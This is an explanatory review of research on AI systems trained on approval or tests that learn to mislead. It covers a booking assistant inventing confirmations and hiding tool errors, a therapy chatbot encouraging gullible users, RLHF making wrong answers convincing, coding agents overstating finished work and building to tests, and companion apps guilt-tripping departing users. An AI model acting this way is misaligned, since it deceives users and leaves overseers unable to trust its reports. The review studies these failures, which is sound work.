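The team also asked the trained booking model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. It then typically stopped inventing bookings but still didn't mention the error. In a conversation about a flight to Bali, its reasoning included the sentence "Mentioning the error is not helpful," and its reply would have left the user unaware that the search had failed.

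### When only 2% of users are easily misled

All the users in the booking task were equally easy to mislead because none of them could check the claim at the time, as Carroll points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work. The result for a mixed population comes from a different task, in which the model was a therapy chatbot for users who described an urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs. Some users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, and others to replies that helped them resist.

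When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model still learned to encourage those users, while behaving appropriately with the other 98%. The average rating from these easily misled users rose from 4.30 to 6.50, and the average from the others rose slightly, from 6.79 to 7.14. A model trained only with easily misled users scored 8.61 with them and 1.42 with the others. Including the other users in training therefore kept the model from encouraging everyone, but did not protect the users who were easily misled.

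The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation included notes about the user, which described easily misled users as gullible. In further tests, half the users were easily misled. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model still learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging users who liked red and not those who liked blue. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model could use what users said next, but it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily misled users and 20% of those with other users.

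If a coding agent could tell from a conversation that a user always runs the tests herself, it might learn to write honest final reports for her and overstate its success to users who don't. Ratings from careful users would then do little to protect other users. Williams and colleagues did not test this.

### What the attempted fixes achieved

The first fix, mixing standard safety data into the training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the therapy model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer while it went on encouraging harmful behaviour.

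Those tests didn't detect the booking problem either. The model that had learned to confirm failed bookings had the same average scores as the original model on both sycophancy tests and the toxicity test. The tests contained no failed tasks to report on, so the model had no opportunity to make the kind of false claim it had learned.

The second fix used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the assistant trained on them. In the booking task, the filter was well placed to catch false confirmations because it could see the tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The false confirmations stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The original model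 had mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. The model trained without the filter invented a $50 pass, while the model trained with it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never discover that the assistant had changed the subject because of an error. The filter often failed to flag the change of subject as harmful. Honestly reporting the error still earned low ratings, so blocking one way to avoid reporting it made the others more attractive.

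The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy task. It detected most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of training it was removing nearly all of them. According to the team's online post, which has the same title as the paper, the model learned from the mild conversations that remained. Among these, slightly more encouraging replies still got higher ratings, and the model extended the pattern to extreme ones. If the same happened with final reports, removing every outright false claim from the training data might not be enough, because slightly rosy reports would still get higher ratings than plain ones.

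### How far the simulated users can be trusted

The experiment's biggest weakness is that no real person rated anything. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if real feedback were misleading only some of the time. The post adds that the absolute number of misleading examples probably matters more than their share of the data. Even if a real booking tool failed only once in fifty attempts, a popular assistant would still produce many failed bookings to learn from.

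The simulated users' dislike of bad news is harder to defend. A real customer might give a decent rating to an assistant that said the system was down and gave her the restaurant's phone number. Whether honesty gets better ratings depends on this and on when people rate. As a rough calculation, suppose an honest report of an error gets 2.9 and a false confirmation gets 8.3, using the averages from before and after training, but a user who has discovered the failure gives the confirmation a 1. The honest report then averages higher only if more than 74% of ratings for false confirmations come after the user discovers the failure. If users are more forgiving and give the honest report a 6, the threshold falls to about 32%. Most feedback buttons today appear directly below the reply, so even the lower threshold could be hard to reach.

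The result held across more than one model and training method. Williams and colleagues also found a large increase in harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. Conversations of up to ten steps produced no more harm than those of one or two. The team attributes this to unstable training, so it is unclear how the model would behave in the long sessions where end-weighting would matter most.

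### Wrong work that people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well real people could judge a model's work before and after the model's RLHF training, using two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs, each with 7 billion parameters.

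The team used PPO to train two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed its problem's two simplest tests. They chose two because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

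Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python. These evaluators judged work on 250 questions from each dataset without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

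RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed. Approval is the share of all outputs that they accepted as correct, and the error rate is the share that they misjudged, either by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
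|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

These figures also show where the extra approval came from. If accuracy didn't change at all, the rise in approval is the increase in wrong outputs accepted plus the increase in right outputs accepted. The rise in the error rate is the first of these minus the second, because accepting a right output is not an error. Solving for both gives the following estimates for every 100 outputs:

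| Task and training reward | Extra wrong outputs accepted | Extra right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 11 | −5 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 8 | 1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14 | 0 |

Almost all the extra approval therefore went to wrong work. A company that looked only at approval would have seen an improvement in all three cases.

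Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors judging the model's answers after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so the extra errors didn't come from less effort.

### How the wrong work came to look right

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up a quotation with figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. It also selected real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors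 easier to notice. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and made subtler reasoning errors.

The trained model wrote programs that got past the evaluators' checks. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The evaluator rejected the original model's program for the same problem because it failed the first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

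Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was very good at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on faulty programs from the model trained on approval.

### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the reward was to blame, the team repeated the training but rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than the training method alone, caused most of the problem.

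The programming results show that automated tests can also teach a model to write programs that mislead people. The model learned to do this without any human ratings during training because the two tests used to grade its programs resembled the checks that people make. Replacing human raters with automated tests removes the incentive to mislead only if the tests check much more than a hurried person would.

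The time limit is the main reason to doubt how far these results generalise. Evaluators had three minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and judge the argument. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour just to read it. With an hour they would surely have caught more. But the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and training on their judgements still produced more convincing wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also note that they studied only these two tasks and asked only whether each output was correct, so more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

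### Outcomes that raters can't see and work they can't check in time

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage or program in front of them and could have found the errors with more time or skill. Users in the booking task could not have found the failure by reading more carefully, because the only evidence was in the tool's error message. They resemble the rater in the earlier graphics software example, except that the agent also tells them how the task went. More time would help people judge Wen and colleagues' programs but not a failed booking, for which users need to see the tool's record or rate the assistant later.

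Only the booking result concerns an ending, because the false confirmation is about how a task turned out, as an agent's final report is. But the result isn't evidence that raters give endings extra weight, because the simulated users rated each reply separately and the team averaged those ratings with equal weight.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged whole arguments and programs. In the paper's examples, the models open with the same sentence before and after training, such as "I think Answer B is right." Training improved the argument for that claim but didn't move the claim to the end or make it sound more confident. The models submitted their programs without any message that could oversell them.

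Williams and colleagues regard Wen and colleagues' study, which used real people, as support for their own results and probably a conservative estimate. They argue that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it but can learn a great deal about a user. The study reasonably supports the general claim that training on approval can teach a model to mislead the people who give that approval. It doesn't show that real customers would reward a false booking confirmation as generously as the simulated ones did, because nobody in the study received a report on a task whose outcome was hidden.

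Both experiments used older and much smaller models than the assistants companies now sell. Approval training would still give a more capable model an incentive to claim success falsely, but that model might complete more bookings and so have fewer failures to hide, or it might write false reports that are harder to spot.

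## How often coding agents overstate what they finished

Commercial coding agents also falsely claim success, and many developers keep logs that contain these claims. Two 2026 studies of thousands of these logs give a rough idea of how common the problem is, but neither can show what in training produced it.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most sessions came from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share. The agents included Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

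The team looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session and listed possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded those the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. It then gave each remaining episode one or more labels for what had gone wrong.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the label was inaccurate self-reporting, meaning that the agent misreported the current state of its work. For example, it might claim a success that hadn't happened, report an action it hadn't taken or overstate how much it had covered. Wrong predictions didn't count.

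In one such episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that agents misreport their work in more than a fifth of sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, or 0.18 per session. Some sessions probably contained several, so the proportion with at least one is likely below 18%. The study didn't count the agents' final reports, so we can't calculate what fraction of them were false.

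The figure also excludes every false report that the developer believed, corrected without comment or discovered after the session. A convincing false report produces no complaint and might get a good rating. The true number of false reports is therefore probably higher, by an unknown amount.

Errors in the method matter less. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. On another 100, GPT-5.4's labels for what went wrong matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time. But the developers publish their logs, and they may not use agents the way a company's staff would.

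Tang and colleagues don't say how many of the inaccurate reports were premature claims of success, although their description of the category consists mainly of such claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) provides the closest figure. It examines 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the task's success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its code for creating the tables discarded every instruction it received.

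If the same proportion held in Tang and colleagues' data, about 2,500 episodes would be overstatements of success, or one for every eight sessions. This estimate is rough because an agent may admit to a false claim of success more readily than to a faulty technical explanation, which would make 69.3% too high for complaints in general.

### Why the share grew

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained less per message they sent, but a larger share of their complaints involved agents inaccurately reporting their own work. That share can rise even if agents misreport their work less often. For example, if complaints fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and those about misreporting fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

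Some of the rise came from a shift toward terminal sessions, in which developers used agents in a window for typing commands instead of inside a code editor. These sessions were concentrated in the later months, and misreporting made up a larger share of the complaints in them.

| | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12,231 | 8,343 |
| Share of complaints involving inaccurate self-reporting | 20.36% | 26.66% |
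| Complaints per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Complaints about self-reporting per 100 user messages (rough estimate) | 2.7 | 1.4 |

When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share can also be misleading. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints in terminal sessions, but the last row, which multiplies the two rows above it, shows that developers there complained about it roughly half as often per message. They may have had fewer false reports to complain about, or they may have delegated larger tasks and checked less of the work.

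### Overselling without a complaint

Someone who reads a whole log can sometimes find a false report that the developer missed, because the log also contains the output of the agent's tools. In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, had a language model check the logs of 8,600 sessions for such reports. Some sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Transluce used "overselling" in much the same sense as earlier sections, but counted only messages that would mislead a reasonable user about the state of the work.

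Transluce used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the judge and told it to collect the agent's claims about its work, then look for evidence in the tool output and the agent's written reasoning. A claim counted if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. It didn't count if the agent mentioned that particular gap in the same message, or if an accurate report would have required knowledge the agent lacked. A claim still counted if the agent corrected it later, since the user had already read it.

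The judge also classed a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as a false report about untested code that was already live, or involved flagrant conduct, such as inventing a test result. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest argument it could that no overselling had occurred, and could overturn the verdict. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

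In one case, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent named in its reasoning a choice that the user had supposedly made. It saved these choices in a file of decisions and presented a summary of "Decisions Captured". The user replied that they were confused because they hadn't been asked anything. Transluce classed the case as severe because the agent had invented the entire record, even though the file did little harm and the agent withdrew it after the user objected.

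In an example that didn't count as overselling, a user pasted the output of a failed check and asked the agent to restore some missing lists, correct a version number and run the tests. The agent made the changes and reported that all 10 tests of the relevant kind passed, as did all 256 in the wider suite, with eight integration tests left out. Those numbers matched the tool output. The agent also guessed, without evidence, why someone had removed the lists, but this didn't count either because it wouldn't change what any reasonable user did.

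In a third example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. Transluce counted this as overselling, but not severe overselling, because the user could check the menu at a glance.

The 1.8% is more likely to be too low than too high. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only the cases that the first judge had flagged as severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find cases the first judge had missed. The first judge was instructed to treat anything uncertain as not severe, and Transluce found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements. The first judge may also have rated writing that resembled its own less severely. It was a Claude model, and Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses whose author was recorded.

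The figures of 1.8% of sessions and 0.18 episodes per session are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues counted every misreport a developer complained about, however trivial, while Transluce counted only severe cases, whether or not a developer complained. The two studies are not independent, because both used SWE-chat and could include the same sessions. If SWE-chat's developers use agents in unusual ways, both results would be affected.

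### One researcher's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). It draws mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He writes that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to make the work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, and he doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage.

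In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits for a slow operation. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

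On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model told him the task was done. He discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. He says he almost never saw a model volunteer that it was unsure whether it had done a good job.

Greenblatt describes his use as unusual. He often gave the models very difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, and let them run for a long time without supervision. He expects much less overselling when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. His account gives useful detail about individual cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents oversell their work. He also can't always tell whether a model was misleading him or had failed to understand the task.

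He gave a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. These forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

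### What the companies measure

Anthropic has released several models since then, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to its *Announcements*. Companies describe their tests of a new model in a system card. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

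Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on unverified claims from subagents, which are agents it starts to do parts of a task. If a subagent falsely reports that its part is finished, the main agent's final report can be wrong even though the main agent made nothing up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The heading suggests concern about models that hide an obstacle to a task, as the booking assistant did when its tool returned an error.

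*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's card for those two models by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a fourteenfold fall, though the figures are second-hand. A rate as high as 65.2% probably comes from situations chosen to tempt a model into a misleading summary, so neither number measures how often users receive one.

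The rate fell in the direction Greenblatt predicted, but that doesn't show whether his forecast is right. He argues that overselling is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. As models improve, a fixed set of test tasks becomes easier for them, so the measured rate can fall even if users who give the new model harder work see no improvement. He also found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved worse in his own work than their system cards led him to expect.

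A model can have a low overall risk rating and still write inaccurate final reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but a model with that rating could easily tell a developer that a test it never ran had passed.

### Graders that reward the appearance of completion

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how hard-to-check work is graded during training. If the grader is a language model that relies on the agent's own account, a report that lists many achievements and omits the gaps could get a better grade than a frank one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites evidence that such graders can rely on superficial signs of completion, including confident closing language. An agent could therefore learn to end its reports confidently even if no human ever rates them.

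Greenblatt's observations fit this explanation. The parts of a task that the models skipped were usually the harder ones, where an attempt might visibly fail and no simple program could confirm success. If a grader penalises visible failures but overlooks missing parts, a model would score higher by skipping a hard part without saying so than by trying it and failing.

Automated tests can also encourage work that only looks complete. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table as a library, meaning code that other programs can call. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests and varied the agents' access to the tests across 18 runs.

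Without access to the tests, the agents built the library but left it unfinished. When they could use the tests as they worked, they got nearly perfect scores by putting the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the library was either missing or unused. A developer who saw only the score would think the agent had delivered what she asked for.

The researchers didn't train the agents in this experiment, so it shows what agents do when a test is available but not how they came to do it. The researchers also examined what the agents built, and an agent could in principle have admitted in its final report that the library was unused. They leave open how common the behaviour is among other agents. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is better evidence of how agents come to behave this way, because they did train a model on test results.

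Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and replies that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. This would explain why complaints about faulty code fell as a share of the total and complaints about misreporting rose. But the rise was not significant within either kind of session, and they didn't examine how any of the agents were trained.

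### Limits on length

A model's context window is the most text it can work with at once. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5, with a window of 200,000 tokens, often declared a task finished just before it reached that limit. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. He suspects that training may have penalised long attempts, or cut off attempts that reached the limit and counted them as failures.

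A limit on length could explain why an agent stops, but not why it then says it has finished, since it could instead list what remains. Such a limit probably leads to false reports only when the grader can also be fooled.

An invented example shows how the two could combine. Suppose a finished task scores 1, an attempt that gets cut off scores 0, and an agent that keeps working has a 30% chance of being cut off. Continuing then averages 0.7. Stopping and honestly reporting what is missing scores 0.5. Stopping and falsely claiming success scores 1 if it fools the grader, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8.

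The false claim is the agent's best choice here. If the grader caught every false claim, the best choice would be to continue. If the risk of a cut-off also rose to 60%, continuing would be worth only 0.4, and the best choice would be to stop and report honestly. A strict limit would then produce more unfinished work, but the reports would be accurate.

Opus 4.6 stopped with hundreds of thousands of tokens left, which the simplest version of this explanation doesn't easily explain. The model might have kept a habit learned under tighter limits, or a penalty on length might apply long before the context window is full. Greenblatt doesn't have the training details that would show which is right.

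### Plain error

An agent can also report success falsely because the evidence it saw indicated success. For example, it might misspell the name of a test file when it runs the tests. Some test programs then find nothing to run and still signal success. The agent's statement that the tests passed would be false, but the cause would be a typo and a badly designed tool.

Tests can mislead an agent even when they run and pass. In Greenblatt's conversion task, the tests passed because they were testing the old code. A careful programmer would have noticed this, and a better model might too. Some false reports should therefore disappear as models become more capable, even if the rewards stay the same.

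In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents had a warning in at least 43 of 300 failed attempts (14.3%). In those attempts, the agent's own test output named a test that also failed in the final grading, and the last result for that test was a failure. The true figure is probably higher, since agents often print only a summary of their test results.

The agents in those 43 attempts had evidence that something was wrong, but their final reports weren't necessarily false, because an agent could have mentioned the failed test. In the other 257, the agents may have had no warning, so many of the false reports could have been honest mistakes.

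Greenblatt's experience suggests that error doesn't fully explain these overstatements. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The model evidently had access to that information, although he is unsure whether it used it when writing the original report. The direct question may also have prompted it to check something it would otherwise have overlooked.

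Transluce's severe cases are further evidence that error alone doesn't explain false reports, because its judge was told to exclude genuine misunderstandings from this category. Misreading a test result wouldn't explain why an agent that received 16 empty answers recorded 16 specific decisions. But in about 48% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, Tang and colleagues' labelling model couldn't determine the cause from the log.

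### Whether user ratings play a part

None of this evidence shows that user ratings cause false reports. Anthropic says it doesn't train on Claude Code's session survey, which is some reason to doubt that ratings are the cause there. Most of the SWE-chat evidence concerns Claude models, which other human judgements could still have influenced, such as annotators' comparisons or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Anthropic's chat apps. But graders that reward apparent completion would produce the same behaviour even without these judgements.

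To test whether ratings create an incentive to overstate finished work, a company would need logs that include the agent's final report, the user's rating and an independent test of the work. It could then compare the ratings of honest and false reports on failed tasks. It would also need to know when each user gave the rating, to separate users who had already run the code from those who had only read the report. If false reports earned no higher ratings even from users who hadn't yet checked the work, ratings would be an unlikely cause of the overstatement.

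Even if users rated false reports higher, that would not show that the model had learned from the ratings. To test this, a company would have to train two copies of the same model identically, except that one copy's reward also included user ratings. Both copies would then attempt the same tasks, some of them impossible, and the company would measure the share of each copy's failures that it falsely reported as successes. Measuring false reports as a share of all tasks would favour whichever copy failed less often. If the rate rose from 10% to 15% of failures, about 690 failed tasks per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

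A third copy could learn from the ratings of users who saw the finished work but not the agent's report. If false claims became more common only in the copy whose raters had read the reports, that would be good evidence that users were rewarding the reports rather than the work. Cursor, which already trains Composer on users' responses, may have some of the data for the simpler comparison of ratings, if it can test whether the work in its logs was correct.

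## How deployed chat assistants end replies and say goodbye

Chat assistants seldom have a finished task to report on. Most of their replies end with the answer, a question, an offer of more help or, occasionally, a goodbye. ChatGPT's closings changed enough in early 2026 that technology columnists wrote about them, and OpenAI announced that it was toning some of them down.

### From "Want me to…" to "If you want…"

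ChatGPT used to end many replies by asking whether the user wanted something more. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a writer describes trying to turn this off. A settings switch that seemed to control it made no difference, and neither did adding "Do not ask follow-up questions" to the box where users describe how ChatGPT should behave. The questions stopped only when the writer entered a blunter rule, that ChatGPT should never end a response with a question.

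By March 2026, offers had largely replaced the questions. In PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026), a columnist who had returned to ChatGPT after months of using its rivals was relieved that it no longer asked whether he wanted to know more about some detail of his home computer setup. It now made offers that he could skip, though he accepted them more often than not.

Another writer disliked the new style. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, ChatGPT explains a heart valve replacement well, then offers to explain what having one feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had one. The writer calls this clickbait and reports seeing some version of it after almost every response. This is a teaser closing, a last line that hints at further content so that the user keeps talking.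 Such a line can also be useful, because someone facing the operation would want the survival rates, while a shorter answer with an offer of more may suit everyone else.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model on March 3, shows replies from the old and new models to four prompts. Three of each model's four replies end by inviting another message, and the fourth is a poem. Some of the invitations are reasonable, such as asking for an arrow's speed, which is needed to calculate its flight.

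The baseball example is harder to defend. A user asked which signing was the biggest of the off-season and why it mattered for the sport's long-term outlook. The old model, GPT-5.2 Instant, wrote a long answer and then offered to explain whether the deal helps competitive balance or "quietly undermines it", which is close to what the user had already asked. GPT-5.3 Instant offered to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, and added that this was an interesting signal about what comes next for the league. OpenAI's commentary discusses the relevance of the two replies but not their endings.

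Thirteen days later, on March 16, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that improves its follow-up tone and reduces "teaser-style phrasing". The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives three examples of this phrasing, "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". It doesn't give a reason for the change, a count of teasers before and after, or the method OpenAI used. It also covers only GPT-5.3 Instant, although TechRadar had complained about GPT-5.4 Thinking too.

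On May 5 a newer model became the default. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", but the announcement again gives no count. It includes two replies from the new model and two from GPT-5.3 Instant, and none of the four ends with an offer. We would expect this if the March update had worked, but OpenAI picked the examples and the prompts were different.

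Another update on May 28 was meant to improve pacing and reduce overlong replies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for mid-August to October 30 list no other change to how replies end, although GPT-6 models reached ordinary chats on October 7. How replies end may have changed without an announcement.

According to the same notes, a test feature in Codex has suggested the user's next message in the message box after the agent responds since October 9. The user can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The product can therefore prompt the user to continue even when the reply makes no offer, and a count of offers in the reply text would miss that prompt.

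### How often users say goodbye

A goodbye from the user is the clearest sign that a conversation is about to end. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues counted goodbyes for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a study of apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They did this by searching users' messages for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl".

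| Source of the conversations | Conversations | Share with a user's farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, an older chatbot for casual talk | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| An earlier experiment with a GPT-4-based companion | 2,198 | 11.8% |

Most users left without using any of these expressions, which supports the earlier objection that an assistant usually can't tell which reply will be its last. The share of conversations containing one was higher among longer conversations and passed 50% among some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are especially likely to say goodbye. But part of the increase may occur because the team searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more messages that could contain a match. If every message had a 1% chance of containing one of the 60 expressions, about 10% of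 ten-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message conversations would contain a match.

These figures describe what users write. The closest figure for what an assistant writes comes from Meta's chatbot trained without hearts, which used "bye" in 0.72% of its replies. That can't be compared directly with the user figures, which are shares of conversations rather than replies. People who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with a spreadsheet probably say goodbye less often than people talking to a companion chatbot, but none of the three collections covers a general assistant.

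### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot before sending a randomly chosen farewell. The team then analysed the chatbot's next reply.

Of the 1,200 farewells sent, 37% drew a reply that used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving ("You're leaving already?"). Others mentioned something the user would miss, such as a selfie the character had taken that day, or described the character holding the user back.

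Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o played the user and was instructed to ask follow-up questions and encourage engaging replies, so the simulated user seemed keen to talk and then left after four exchanges. This could have affected the result, because "You're leaving already?" is a more natural response to such a user than to someone who has chatted for an hour. But an app might press harder on a user who has talked to it every night for a year, and the test could not have detected this.

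The 37% is also a share of farewells rather than of conversations. If 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations include a farewell, as in the counts above, users would meet one of these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Where half of users say goodbye, the figure would be nearly one in five. These estimates are rough because the counts include only one of the six apps, Flourish.

Most of these companies earn more when people stay longer. Three of the apps showed advertisements at the time, and all except Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, and the team included it as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate users.

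The team then ran four experiments with 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics work. Manipulative farewells increased what people did after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, on measures such as time spent, messages sent and words written, though most of the increases were smaller. The largest increase is so high partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. If they wrote an average of 0.25 further messages after a plain goodbye (an invented figure), a fourteenfold increase would bring that to 3.5.

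People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. A system that counts messages would count an angry reply like "I said I have to go" as a success.

In the last experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to speak badly of it. People also thought the company faced a greater risk of legal action. Coercive or needy messages drew the worst reactions. The experiment measured whether people intended to quit, and people who say they will quit an app often don't. But if the pattern holds for paying customers, a company that uses these tactics could lose subscribers in exchange for conversations that last a few minutes longer.

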